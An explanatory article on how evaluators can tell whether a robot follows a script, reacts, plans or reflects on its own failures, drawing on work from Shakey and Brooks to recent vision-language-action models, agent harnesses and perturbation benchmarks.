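# How to tell reflective planning from scripted behaviour in robots

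## What scripted, reactive, planned and reflective behaviour mean

Robots that work outside a fenced production line meet conditions nobody prepared for, and often fail. The control software may then follow a sequence fixed in advance, react to the latest sensor reading, compare possible futures before the robot moves, or examine the current plan and change it. Because all four can produce the same movements, judging whether a robot planned, or changed its plan for a reason, requires knowing what each involves and when their results would differ.

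### One missed grasp, four mechanisms

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a cup. The gripper comes down, closes beside the handle and rises empty. The arm pauses, moves two centimetres to the left, comes down again and lifts the cup. At least four kinds of software could produce this behaviour.

Scripted behaviour is behaviour whose sequence or branches were fixed before the run, either by a person or by a training process. A simple example is a retry loop that a programmer wrote by hand. If the finger sensors register nothing after the gripper closes, the robot raises its arm, shifts it by a fixed amount and closes the gripper again, up to three times. If the robot pauses before retrying, the programmer may have added a half-second delay to let the sensors settle. A script can contain conditions such as "if empty, try again", because the programmer still chose the response before the robot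 moved.

A reactive policy could produce the same ten seconds of behaviour. Such a policy maps what the robot senses now to its next action without comparing possible futures. After the miss, the camera image shows an open gripper a little to the right of a cup. If the policy was learned from examples in which similar images came just before a movement to the left and down, it outputs a similar movement. It may keep no record of the failed attempt, in which case it handles the second try as it would a first try from that position.

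Planning means forming candidate sequences of future actions, predicting their consequences and using those predictions to choose what to do. A planner in the cup robot would take the new camera image, generate several grasps and arm paths, predict which would end with the cup in the gripper, and run the best. Its second plan differs from its first because the cup or the arm has moved. This procedure does not determine why the first plan failed.

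A reflective system judges its own plan against what happened or what a model predicts, finds what is wrong with the plan, and changes it for that reason. The software might compare the contact it predicted with the contact the fingers registered, infer that the wrist camera is two centimetres out of line, correct its estimate of the camera's position and plan again. The robot then shifts to the left because it has diagnosed the error, and the same correction should appear when it next reaches for a spoon. Reflection in this sense is a kind of computation and does not imply consciousness.

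### Where behaviour comes from and what happens during the run

Discussions of such videos often confuse the question of where a behaviour came from with the question of how the robot produces it at run time. People may have written the behaviour, or a network may have acquired it in training. While it acts, the robot may follow a fixed sequence, react, plan or reflect. An answer to either question leaves the other open, even though "it learned to do that" sounds like evidence of thought and "they programmed it" like evidence against it.

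Learned behaviour can be a memorised script. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of learned robot controllers, cites LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that shifts the objects in a widely used set of simulated arm tasks. Two well-known controllers, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90% on the standard tasks and 0% once the objects stood slightly away from their training positions. Nobody had programmed those movements, but the trained networks worked much like a recording. A later model, π0.5, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. A score of zero does not show what the networks computed, and poor vision may have contributed. Still, the high scores at the old positions had not revealed the weakness.

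A program can also be revised extensively during development and then run unchanged. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), an AI coding agent develops a control program by interacting with a robot. The developers freeze the program before evaluating it on eight real-world tasks, and neither a human nor the coding agent takes part after that. The decision rules stay fixed, but sensor readings change the values they compute, so the arm can still go to the object wherever it is. Unless such a program itself searches over action sequences, the robot is following a script, with sensor readings supplying some of the values.

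The opposite combination, hand-written software that plans, is more than fifty years old. From 1966 to 1972, the research institute SRI worked on a wheeled robot nicknamed Shakey. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) records that it could perform tasks that required planning, route-finding and rearranging simple objects. Its planning program, STRIPS, kept a model of the rooms, doors and boxes as a list of logical statements. For each action, STRIPS specified what must be true beforehand and which statements the action would add or delete. It then searched for a sequence of actions whose predicted result made the goal statement true.

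*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, a second program that carried out the plan. For each point in the plan, PLANEX1 computed the set of statements that had to hold for the remaining steps to succeed. Before every action it tested these sets, starting from the end of the plan. If the final set held, the task was complete. Otherwise PLANEX1 looked for the latest set that held and executed the action that came next. If no set held, it called STRIPS for a new plan to make one of them hold. PLANEX1 needed no special rule for retrying, because when an action failed, the same set usually remained the latest one that held, so the program selected the same action again.

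Fikes describes an anticipated scenario rather than reporting a recorded run. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model of the rooms puts one box in the wrong place, omits another and lists a closed door as open. The robot drives towards the first box and bumps into the omitted one. It backs off, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to the model, and PLANEX1 then repeats the driving action on a route around it. Another picture corrects the location of the first box, which turns out to be next to its neighbour already, so PLANEX1 skips the step of pushing the two together. When the robot finds the door closed, none of the sets of conditions holds, and STRIPS plans a route through two other doors. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) then extended the monitor so that it could repeat a failed action with different arguments, such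 as another box that would serve the same purpose.

People wrote all of this software by hand, and it plans by any reasonable standard. It is harder to say whether the software reflects. It explicitly compared expected results with actual ones, and it changed the route because the door was closed. But it could find only faults that its action routines could record, such as an object in the path, an object missing from its place or a shut door. That amounts to reflection over a short list of faults, and the robot would have repeated the same action if the cause had not been on the list.

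Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, rejected this tradition. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed that robots sense their surroundings often enough instead of keeping a stored model up to date, since "the world is its own best model". His robots ran layers of simple state machines, each of which linked sensing to action. The robot Allen treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, added the forces up and moved in the resulting direction. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars whose whole program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. They avoided obstacles, wandered, and followed anything that moved while staying a little way back from it. They kept this distance because the following layer drove the car toward the moving object and the collision layer stopped it, and neither layer held any information about the other. An onlooker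 might nevertheless think that the cars wanted to keep their distance.

Allen, Tom and Jerry are hand-written and reactive, and Brooks stressed that their seemingly goal-directed behaviour came from parts without goals. However, a robot labelled "behaviour-based" may still plan. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks reports later work within the same approach that used representations, expectations, plans, goals and learning. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, a survey of his ideas, quotes him correcting his critics by explaining that he rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine but accepted partial models of the world.

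### What planning requires and what reflection adds

Researchers needed a more exact definition of planning to study the remaining combination, a network that learned to plan. Under older definitions in machine learning, an agent plans if it consults an explicit model of its environment, as the game-playing system MuZero does when it searches through possible continuations of a game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether a network without such a model could plan, so they dropped that requirement and kept three conditions. The agent must form plans (sequences of potential future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. They then looked for all three inside a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

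Each condition excludes a different case. A reactive policy that picks one movement at a time forms no sequence. The retry loop has a sequence, but during the run it doesn't predict where that sequence will lead. The condition about influence excludes a less obvious case, a robot that computes a sensible plan and displays it to its operators but takes its movements from another part of the software.

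The level at which a robot plans also matters. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a cup that has to go into a closed cabinet. Task planning determines that the cabinet must be opened first, motion planning determines the path of the arm, and control determines the force of the grip. Many robots search at one of these levels and follow a script at another. For example, the hand-written retry loop could call a motion planner for every movement of the arm. An evaluator who found that planner in the code could correctly report that the robot plans its paths, but not that it plans its recovery.

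A robot can replan after a failure without reflecting. In model-predictive control, a common technique, the robot searches for a good sequence of actions, executes only the first part, takes new observations and searches again. It does this whether or not anything has gone wrong. If a cup is heavier than the model assumes, each new search uses the same wrong weight and may keep producing the same weak grip.

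Reflection adds an account of the failure. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how robots respond to their own mistakes, tests separately whether an agent detects a failure, diagnoses its cause and adapts its actions. Its tasks are built around traps, which repetition cannot fix, rather than slips, which it can. A single sensor in the gripper can detect a failure, and a retry loop adapts when it shifts the arm. Reflection also requires the diagnosis to connect the two, so that a different diagnosis would have led to a different change. The phrase "for that reason" in the definition of reflection refers to this connection, which an evaluator can test by varying the diagnosis.

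A successful retry is weak evidence that the robot diagnosed the problem correctly. Hu and colleagues note that it shows the repair was useful, but that confirming the cause takes further evidence. The shift of two centimetres may have worked because the camera was out of line, because the first touch had rolled the cup, or because this robot picks up cups four times out of five whatever it does. Failure is also ambiguous, because a robot may identify the cause correctly but have no way to fix it, in which case it is sensible to stop or ask for help.

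Reflection can also come before any physical failure, when a system tests its plan against a prediction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes one such method, Feng and colleagues' Reflective Planning, which uses imagined future states to reconsider the choice of skills. Here too, the imagined outcome has to change the choice, and different imagined outcomes have to change it in different ways.

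### The controllers an evaluator is likely to meet

The labels used for current robots describe how a controller is built and only partly indicate how it chooses actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a policy, which selects actions, from a planner, which proposes subgoals or evaluates alternatives, and a world model, which predicts future states. A policy can work without a planner or a world model.

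A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. Kadam and Parsa write the result as a policy π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ is what the network receives at time t (the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions) and Aₜ is a chunk of H consecutive future actions, starting with aₜ. A chunk resembles a plan because it extends into the future, but the formula doesn't require the network to compare one chunk with another.

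The formula also includes no information about the past. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLA models receive input from only the current time step, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and partly because networks trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the right action. Such a controller can take account of an earlier failure only if the failure left a visible trace. A cup knocked over in the first attempt will show in the next image, but if the gripper slid off and the cup stayed put, the next image may match the one before the attempt, and the network has no basis for doing anything new. Some models do keep a memory, and others write out a subtask or a chain of reasoning before they act, so this has to be checked for each model.

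A world-action model predicts future images or states as well as actions. Most current ones start from a model that generates video, whereas a VLA model starts from one that interprets pictures and text. Predicting the future is only one of the three conditions for planning, so a robot with a world-action model does not necessarily plan. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) points out that such a model may use its predictions to plan or to evaluate actions, but that its architecture does not require this. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) identifies a group of these models that predict the future only during training and then generate actions from the current observation alone. A robot with such a model is reactive when it runs. Cosmos Policy, as Hu and colleagues describe it, predicts a future state and a value for each candidate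 chunk of actions, then executes the candidate with the highest value. When it works this way, it meets all three conditions, at least over the length of a chunk.

In the newest arrangement, agent-as-policy, a general multimodal AI model controls the robot by calling tools or writing code. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Code as Policies, an earlier method in which a language model writes a program before the task starts. The program's control flow stays fixed during the task, and recovery from failure follows branches already in the program. In Jia and colleagues' system, the agent keeps working throughout the task. If a part fails to go into its slot, the agent can request a closer view, recompute the alignment or approach from another direction. It chooses each tool call based on the conversation so far, earlier tool results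 and the files in its workspace, so it has a record of the failed attempt. This record makes reflection possible but does not guarantee it, since the agent can still repeat the same motion. Evaluators also cannot infer what happens during a run just from knowing that a project uses an AI agent. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) notes that agents may control a robot directly, write programs for it, or train a policy that then controls it.

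Any such model runs inside a harness, the software that runs its tools and may add memory, checks or retries. Xie and colleagues distinguish an agent harness, such as Codex or Claude Code, which runs the model and passes on its tool calls, from a robot harness, which adds planning, memory or skills on top. The harness may produce part of a recovery that looks thoughtful. In a faster version of their system, Jia and colleagues let the agent submit short batches of movements. Fixed code executes each batch, stops it when a measurement fails or the arm does not reach its target, and returns fresh observations to the agent. The fixed code therefore detects the problem, and the AI model supplies the response. A harness could also order a second attempt after every failure, which would be the programmer's retry loop with a large model inside it.

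### Why a recording cannot settle the matter

The philosopher Ned Block described the general form of the difficulty in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a team that writes down every sensible typed conversation of a given length, and a machine that finds a stored conversation matching what the judge has typed so far and prints the next line. In a test of that length, the machine would answer as sensibly as the team, but only by looking up its answers. Block concluded that any intelligence in those answers belonged to the team.

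Behaviour alone never proves that a robot planned. For any recording of a robot, a table could list each sensor reading and the movement that followed it. A robot that looked up its movements in this table would reproduce the recorded behaviour without predicting, planning or diagnosing anything. The same is true of a longer recording or a series of tests, which would only need a longer table.

The argument concerns what is possible in principle, but the size of the table limits it in practice. If a robot can meet ten distinguishable situations after each of twenty actions, there are 10²⁰ possible histories, and a table with one byte per history would fill a hundred million terabytes. Developers cannot prepare for every history, so an evaluator who picks the test conditions after they have frozen the software can treat a complete table as a very unlikely explanation. This reasoning does not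 count against a reactive policy, because a network can cover a great many situations with one compact mapping. In that case, the evaluator has to find a situation in which the rival mechanisms would act differently and, before the robot moves, write down the behaviour expected from each.

Philosophers also disagree about what a robot would have to do to count as planning. Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), held that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it had them predicts its behaviour reliably across a wide range of cases. On this functional view, a robot plans if its behaviour follows the pattern that planning would produce, including in situations nobody has yet recorded. On a mechanistic view, that pattern is only evidence of planning, and something inside the machine must form plans, evaluate them and use them to influence its actions. Bush and colleagues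 take the mechanistic view. They note that their Sokoban network behaves as if it planned, but that other mechanisms might generate the same behaviour, so finding out whether it plans requires examining its internal workings.

If a robot passed every behavioural test but nobody could find a plan in its network, it would count as a planner by Dennett's standard, but by the mechanistic standard it would either be undecided or not count. The definitions of planning and reflection given above are mechanistic, since they mention predictions and reasons. Behavioural tests provide evidence that a robot meets these definitions, and the evidence gets stronger each time the robot behaves differently from how a rival mechanism would make it behave. Dennett's standard may be enough for someone who only needs to forecast what the robot will do in conditions close to the tested ones.

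The predictions below apply to the robot that missed the cup. They assume that its sensors can detect the change and its arm can carry out the alternative. The column for scene changes separates the mechanisms least well, because a reactive policy with very broad training can behave much like the planner when the scene changes.

| Mechanism | The scene changes (a box now blocks the way to the cup) | The goal changes (the bowl is now worth fetching and the cup is not) | The cause of failure changes (a misaligned camera on one run, a slippery cup on the next) |
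|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written retry loop | Same shift and same number of tries; success only if a branch covers the case | Keeps reaching for the cup unless the programmer wrote a branch for the bowl | Same retry for both causes |
| Reactive policy | Adjusts at once where the view resembles its training; elsewhere it drifts or collides | Follows a new instruction if training covered it; a change in the value of the outcome alone has no effect | Different response only if the cause shows in the current image; otherwise the same motion again |
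| Planner that searches again | Finds a way round, including routes absent from its training, if its model contains the box | Produces a new sequence for the bowl without retraining | Searches again from the same false assumption and may repeat the failed grasp |
| System that diagnoses its failure | Finds a way round, and corrects its model if the predicted route turns out blocked | Produces a new sequence for the bowl and carries over the camera correction | Corrects the camera estimate in one case and changes the grip in the other |

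## Finding out how the robot is controlled

Tests that distinguish these mechanisms take robot time, and inspecting the system first can rule out some mechanisms with less effort. If the software's only response to a miss is a loop with a fixed sideways shift, an evaluator doesn't need to test whether the robot diagnoses its misses. An evaluator who knows what triggers the second attempt can also make later tests more precise by varying that trigger.

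The first questions below can settle a case on their own. If a person steered the robot or choreographed its motion, that person supplied at least part of the behaviour, and the remaining questions apply only to what the person left to the robot.

| Question | What to ask for | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Was a person steering? | The operator's station, the radio or network link, and a record of every human input during the run | "Autonomous" may describe the walking while a person picks the tasks or supplies the voice |
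| Did someone choreograph the motion? | Any motion file with timestamps, and a list of the sensor readings that can change the order of movements | A balance controller can react to a shove while the sequence stays fixed |
| Which parts did people write by hand? | The lists of actions, conditions and error codes | A learned planner may direct scripted movements, or a script may direct learned ones |
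| What triggers a retry? | The condition in the code, its threshold and the limit on attempts | A pause may come from a timer or a random check |
| Did the training data contain recoveries? | The failed attempts in the dataset, and who or what supplied the corrections | A recovery that looks inventive may be common in the data |
| What does the harness add? | Results for the same model with and without it, and the contents of any memory before the run | Earlier runs may have taught the harness where this task goes wrong |
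| Which logs exist? | Timestamped observations, candidate plans, chosen actions and triggers, for failed runs too | A written explanation in the log may have had no effect on the action |

### Operators and rehearsed motion

On 10 October 2024 Tesla showed its Optimus humanoids dancing, serving guests and talking with them at a company event. News organisations then found that people had operated the robots remotely for much of this, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した*, a page on a Japanese compilation site that cites Business Insider Japan. If a remotely operated robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the recovery is evidence of the operator's judgement.

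A remote operator may move every joint, choose from a menu of skills, or take over only when the robot gets stuck. Occasional takeovers are easy to leave out of a description because the robot did most of the work alone. But they come just after a failure, when the robot's own response would best show whether it can reconsider a plan.

Makers often do not say who or what is in control. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports a 28 October 2026 check of ten videos from robot makers. In three, all from Figure, the maker stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and one from AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five gave no indication (three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH). The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. The sample is small, and even a clear label is only the maker's claim.

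Unitree's launch post for its H2-X humanoid that month carried no such label either, although the company had marked an earlier post "Fully Autonomous". The day after the unveiling, the H2-X attempted a side flip during a kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou, fell and lost part of a leg. Three days later Unitree had not commented, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). The fall does not rule out choreography, because a robot replaying a recorded routine can fall if the floor is more slippery than in rehearsal. A robot can also fall when its operator has just pressed the button for a flip. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need the motion file and would need to know whether any sensor reading could have made the robot skip the flip.

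### Scripted recovery

After ruling out operators and rehearsed motion, the evaluator can list the hand-written parts and look for the condition that starts a retry. A behaviour tree is a common way to organise robot software. It arranges actions and conditions in branches. The software works through these in a set order and moves to an alternative when a step fails. Programmers can attach a list of errors to the tree, each with its own scripted response, such as driving closer when an object is out of reach.

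In *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach*, Merz Hoffmeister, Scassellati and Rakita (2026) kept a fixed list of errors but let a language model write the response. GPT-4o divides an instruction into sub-tasks, states a completion condition for each and writes a behaviour tree to achieve it. While the tree runs, the software checks for three errors: the target is too far away, out of view or absent from the scene. If the software finds one, or if the tree finishes without meeting the condition, it fills in a feedback template and GPT-4o rewrites the tree. The software would detect any other fault, such as an upside-down mug in the coffee machine, only as an unmet condition, and GPT-4o would have to work out the cause from any accompanying images or descriptions.

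The rewriting loop made a large difference in a household simulator. Over 50 trials of each task, the robot put an apple in the fridge 50 times with the loop and 46 times without it, soaked a mug 49 times versus 9, laid a place at the table 45 times versus 7, and brought a mug of coffee 33 times versus 6. But switching off the loop removed both the error message and the second attempt, so the comparison does not show how much the error message itself helped.

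In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) did the reverse and combined a learned detector with a fixed response. They left a VLA model unchanged and attached a small network that uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the current attempt will fail. When the estimate passes a threshold (0.99 for the model π0.5), a controller pauses the model, moves the arm back along its recent path for 50 steps and returns control to the model. It does this at most three times per attempt. No part of the system represents why the attempt was failing, although an onlooker who saw the arm hesitate, withdraw and try again might think it had reconsidered its approach.

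On LIBERO-Long, the long multi-step tasks in the LIBERO set, Backtrack cut the failures of three VLA models by 19%, 30% and 48%. The largest gain in success was 7.4 percentage points, from 61.0% to 68.4%. Extra time does not explain the gains, because the models had the same doubled time limit with and without Backtrack. Doubling the limit alone had raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 points. Needless retreats can hurt performance, though. When Landeg and Tambe lowered the threshold for π0.5 to 0.90 and allowed longer retreats, the model did worse than with no retreats.

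All these runs were in simulation, and they do not show why the second attempt often goes better. It may be because the arm returns only roughly to its earlier position, because objects have moved, or because the model samples different actions. A robot can therefore withdraw, try again and succeed noticeably more often without working out what went wrong, so a scripted retreat is a useful control in experiments.

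### What training and the harness contribute

Landeg and Tambe designed the retreat for models trained on few recoveries. Robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so dropping an object can put a model in a situation its training barely covered. Moving the arm back may return it to a more familiar one. If the training data include failures and their corrections, a recovery may be just a reactive policy's learned response. A recovery is more interesting if the data include none, but even then the robot may just have drifted back to a view like those in its training data.

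The harness can matter as much as the model. *FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses π0.5 to move the arm and GPT-6 Astra to review the work, and GPT-6 Astra can also direct corrections. An earlier system used the same two models, reviewed every chunk of actions, and succeeded in 80% of runs on four simulated tasks. FastHarness records how each stage of a task went in earlier runs and reviews less often where the record is good. After an error, it has GPT-6 Astra review every chunk until the repair is confirmed. It succeeded in 97.19% of runs on average.

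That comparison is only suggestive, because Lin and colleagues took the 80% from the earlier system's report and their own figure rests on 65 runs. The gain came entirely from building a tower and sorting objects, while success at folding clothes fell from 100% to 95%. Still, a difference of this size between two systems with the same models is reason enough to ask which harness a robot uses, and which version. The memory also carries over from run to run, so a robot that slows down near where it once dropped a bottle may be doing so because of a stored record. The evaluator should therefore also test it with an empty memory.

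In FastHarness, the triggers for a review include an unfamiliar view, closeness to a remembered error, random audits and a limit on the number of steps between reviews. The run can therefore stop for a review when nothing has gone wrong, so a pause in a video does not show that the robot has noticed a problem.

Logs make it possible to tell such pauses from real corrections. In one FastHarness run, a bottle slipped from the gripper and recovery began at control step 459. The arm grasped the bottle again, normal scheduling resumed at step 509, and the robot was working without review from step 534. In a sorting run, the reviewer found that the next action would release a toy rabbit outside its basket, and correction began before the release. Both logs link the change in behaviour to a particular fault. But a log of recoveries omits undetected faults. In eight sorting runs, the robot returned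 to normal operation after all 16 recoveries. In one clothes-folding run, however, GPT-6 Astra reviewed the work 20 times without starting a recovery, and the task failed.

### Systems with reflection built in

Some developers include a component that they call reflection, a name that covers several different computations. An evaluator can learn from the design what information the component receives, what it outputs and whether the output can change the robot's action. An ablation, which compares the robot's behaviour with the component switched on and off, is needed to find out how often the output does change the action and whether the robot does better as a result.

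*Reflective Planning* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReflectVLM, a system for a simulated assembly task in which interlocking pieces fit into a board only in the right order. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, chooses one of four actions (pick up, insert, reorient or put down) and a piece to apply it to. Hand-written scripts then carry out the movement.

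For each decision, the model receives an image of the table and one of the finished board, and proposes an action. A second network generates an image of how the table would look afterwards. The model proposes its next action from that image, and the process repeats until the plan is five actions long. The model then receives the last predicted image and its plan, and outputs the action that the robot will execute. In one case, it first proposed picking up a purple brick, but chose a yellow one after the predicted image showed little progress.

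If the imagined picture influences the final choice, the model is planning. This is less clearly reflection in the sense used here, because the model outputs a new action without identifying a fault in the old plan. It wasn't trained to identify faults either. An expert program with full access to the simulator followed the model's own attempts and labelled every situation with the correct action, including situations that the model's mistakes had produced. The model learned to output that action, both with and without a picture of the future. The expert's labels could therefore teach it to remove a wrongly placed piece, even though this can look like a change of mind.

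Feng and colleagues tested their system with parts removed to find where its performance came from. OpenAI's o1 model, with no special training, solved 15 of 100 unseen tasks. A model trained only on 5,000 expert demonstrations solved 47.8% of them on average. Adding a tree search over possible action sequences lowered this to 24%, partly because the search overrode valid proposals. A model given three rounds of training on the expert's labels, with no reflection at any stage, solved 77.8%. Success was 82.2% when the training also included pictures of the future but the robot ran without them. Switching reflection on during the run gave 82.4% with generated pictures and 85.4% with futures supplied by the simulator.

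Using the image generator to predict the future at run time therefore added 0.2 percentage points to the success rate and raised the time per decision from 0.45 to 11.1 seconds. The gain was this small even though the generator's training data included a few examples from the test tasks. Feng and colleagues argue that the additional tasks solved with reflection are typically hard ones that need several replans. That may be true of the gains from training and from the simulator, but the gain from generated images is too small to offer much support for it. The success rate came mostly from the expert's labels, though someone who had read only the system's design would probably have credited it to run-time reflection.

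Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Farther and Smarter*, attribute ReflectVLM's weakness partly to the way it judges futures. The vision-language model has to work out from a noisy picture whether the plan is going well. Yang and colleagues trained a separate network, a critic, to estimate the plan's progress as

Δd = d(now) − d(after the plan),

where d is the distance to the finished board, measured by the actions the expert program would still need. If 12 actions remain now and 9 would remain after the plan, Δd is 3. A negative value means that the plan leads away from the goal. The system imagines several futures, has the critic score each one, and gives the scores to the vision-language model in words. It then combines the model's outputs for the different futures into one action. A small classifier skips the whole procedure when the model's internal activity suggests that its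 initial proposal is right, which cuts the average time per decision by about 45% compared with ReflectVLM.

After one round of training on the same kind of assembly task, this system solved 81.2% of unseen tasks, against 56.6% for ReflectVLM. Part of the gap may come from how Yang and colleagues reran ReflectVLM, because Feng and colleagues had reported 66.2% for it after one round. The new system still solved 79.4% when it imagined only one future, so most of the improvement probably comes from the explicit scores and little from the extra futures. Reflection during the run also seems to help this system more than it helped ReflectVLM. The initial proposals already contained 78.9% of the best actions, but revising the others raised success by 18%.

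Yang and colleagues also checked which actions each system revised. Their own system mostly revised actions that would have brought little progress, whereas ReflectVLM revised good and bad ones alike. This is evidence that their system's revisions depend on the quality of the plan, and an evaluator with access to the logs can repeat the check on other systems. However, a progress score can show that a plan leads nowhere without identifying the piece that blocks the way.

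The system in *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also changes after it has acted. It runs three copies of one model. An action model samples several possible actions, and a scoring model gives each a written comment and a score from 0 to 100. The robot carries out the highest-scoring action, and a review model comments on the result. At certain points, such as when the robot leaves a room or has failed repeatedly, the review model rescores earlier actions with hindsight. For example, putting a small object in a roomy compartment may score well at first but badly later, when it turns out to block the only space for a larger object.

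The system turns each revised score s into a reward r = 2s/100 − 1, so a score of 80 becomes 0.6 and a score of 20 becomes −0.6. It then adjusts the action model to make rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely, and trains the scoring model to predict the revised comments. Because the models' weights change during a run, an evaluator repeating a trial from the same starting point has to restore the original weights as well as the scene.

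On simulated household tasks, such as packing objects into tight spaces, the full system succeeded in 33.65% of cases. The best of six other methods reached 11.2%, and ReflectVLM reached 7.19%. The full system's success rate fell to 11.45% without candidate scoring, 12.52% without the later updates and 10.4% without either. The two parts evidently depend on each other. Hong and colleagues suggest that the robot learns little from updates when it tries badly chosen actions, and that its scores remain overconfident when no results correct them. On a real arm that placed objects in a cupboard, the full system fitted 40.6% of the objects in without any training on that arm, compared with 13.1% when both parts were off.

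The comments need more caution. The models learned to write them from examples that GPT-5 had composed, including failures, reflections and scores, so the initial training taught them to produce fluent self-criticism. That training alone produced only the 10.4%, so the rest of the success came from what the system did during the run. But the robot selects among its candidates by score, and the comment may not describe what determined the score.

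Of these systems, *Goal2Skill* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to reflection as defined here. A vision-language model divides the goal into sub-tasks, and π0.5 carries them out. At regular intervals, a verifier classifies the current sub-task as completed, ongoing or failed. A failure, or 320 steps without completion, activates a module that outputs a diagnosis and one of three decisions. "Retry" repeats the sub-task unchanged, "adjust" alters its instruction or settings, and "replan" rewrites the unfinished part of the plan. In the paper's example, a robot takes a drinks can to a scanner, but the scan fails because the barcode is facing the wrong way. A plain retry would fail again for the same reason. The module identifies the problem, and the robot turns the can before scanning it again.

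Programmers limit the robot to at most three attempts at a sub-task and three more rounds of replanning if the goal is still unmet at the end. An error register stores each discrepancy, its supposed cause, the proposed correction and the outcome, which is close to the log an evaluator would want. In one task the verifier miscounted how often the arm swung from side to side, and the system then added a dedicated counting procedure. Unless the evaluator freezes the verifier's software, it may therefore change from one run to the next.

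On the 16 tasks of RoboMME, a benchmark of robot memory, Goal2Skill succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 43.6% for the best competing method. On five tasks from another benchmark, RMBench, the figures were 32.4% and 10.2%. Memory accounts for part of this advantage. When Liu and colleagues removed only the error register, success on three RMBench tasks fell from 35.3% to 28.0%.

The ablation of reflection is unusually informative because the robot could still retry. The verifier still detected failures, but the robot could only repeat the same sub-task. Success on two RMBench tasks fell from 28.0% to 17.5%. Two tasks are not many, and success on one of them was low in both versions, at 10% and 5%, but this is still better evidence for the value of diagnosis than a comparison that also removes the retry.

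In PickHighlight, a RoboMME task in the Goal2Skill logs, the robot has to press a button and then pick up the cubes that become highlighted. The initial plan contained only the button press. Once the highlights appeared, the system added a step for each highlighted cube, which looks like a sensible response to new information. But the recorded reason for the replan is "pick_highlight_post_button", the name of the task followed by the moment the replan occurred. A programmer may have written a branch for exactly this event, or the language model may have made up the label during the run. An evaluator with access to the source code could search for that string, and finding it would mean that somebody had foreseen the replan.

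## Changing the scene or the instruction

Code and logs are often consistent with several mechanisms, and they may show very little about a trained network. In a perturbation test, an evaluator changes something about the task and checks whether the robot's behaviour changes in the way the task now requires. The evaluator must be able to set up the same task many times but doesn't need access to the robot's internals.

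### Running the test

The evaluator freezes the software and runs the unchanged task from several starting positions, recording the success rate and the gripper's path. Repeating some runs exactly shows how much the path varies when nothing has changed. The evaluator then chooses one change to the scene or the instruction, records how a planning robot and a scripted one would each be expected to respond, makes the change and runs the task again.

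Changing several things at once makes the result harder to interpret, because the effects do not simply add up. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied pairs of changes, such as a moved camera and a noisy image, over 2,000 trials. The pairs reduced success by more than would be expected from their separate effects.

The most important property of a change is whether it calls for a different action. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) call changes that do "counterfactual" and all others "nuisance". Swapping the positions of the cup and the bowl, or changing the instruction to name the bowl, is counterfactual because the old movement now fails. Dimming the light, shifting the camera or rewording the instruction is a nuisance change because the old movement still works.

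A robot that repeats its old movement after a counterfactual change is probably following a script, at least in choosing what to do. A failure after a nuisance change may only mean that the network no longer recognises what the camera shows. Success after a nuisance change is weak evidence of anything, since an arm that replayed a recording with no camera would pass every lighting test. Some changes fall between these two kinds. For example, if the arm starts in a different posture, the target stays the same but the path to it has to differ.

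### When the target moves, changes or disappears

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% when objects were moved. Zhou and colleagues also changed a task in which the arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still went for the salad dressing. From example runs, they describe the trajectories as nearly unchanged throughout.

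Part of LIBERO-PRO's evidence about language was unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that the released code took the instruction from the name of the task file, while the changed wording was inside the file. On the new tasks, the robot therefore received the old instruction but the simulator scored it on the new task, so it was almost certain to fail. High scores for paraphrases were not evidence that the robot could handle them, because it never received any. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. It did not affect the tests in which objects moved.

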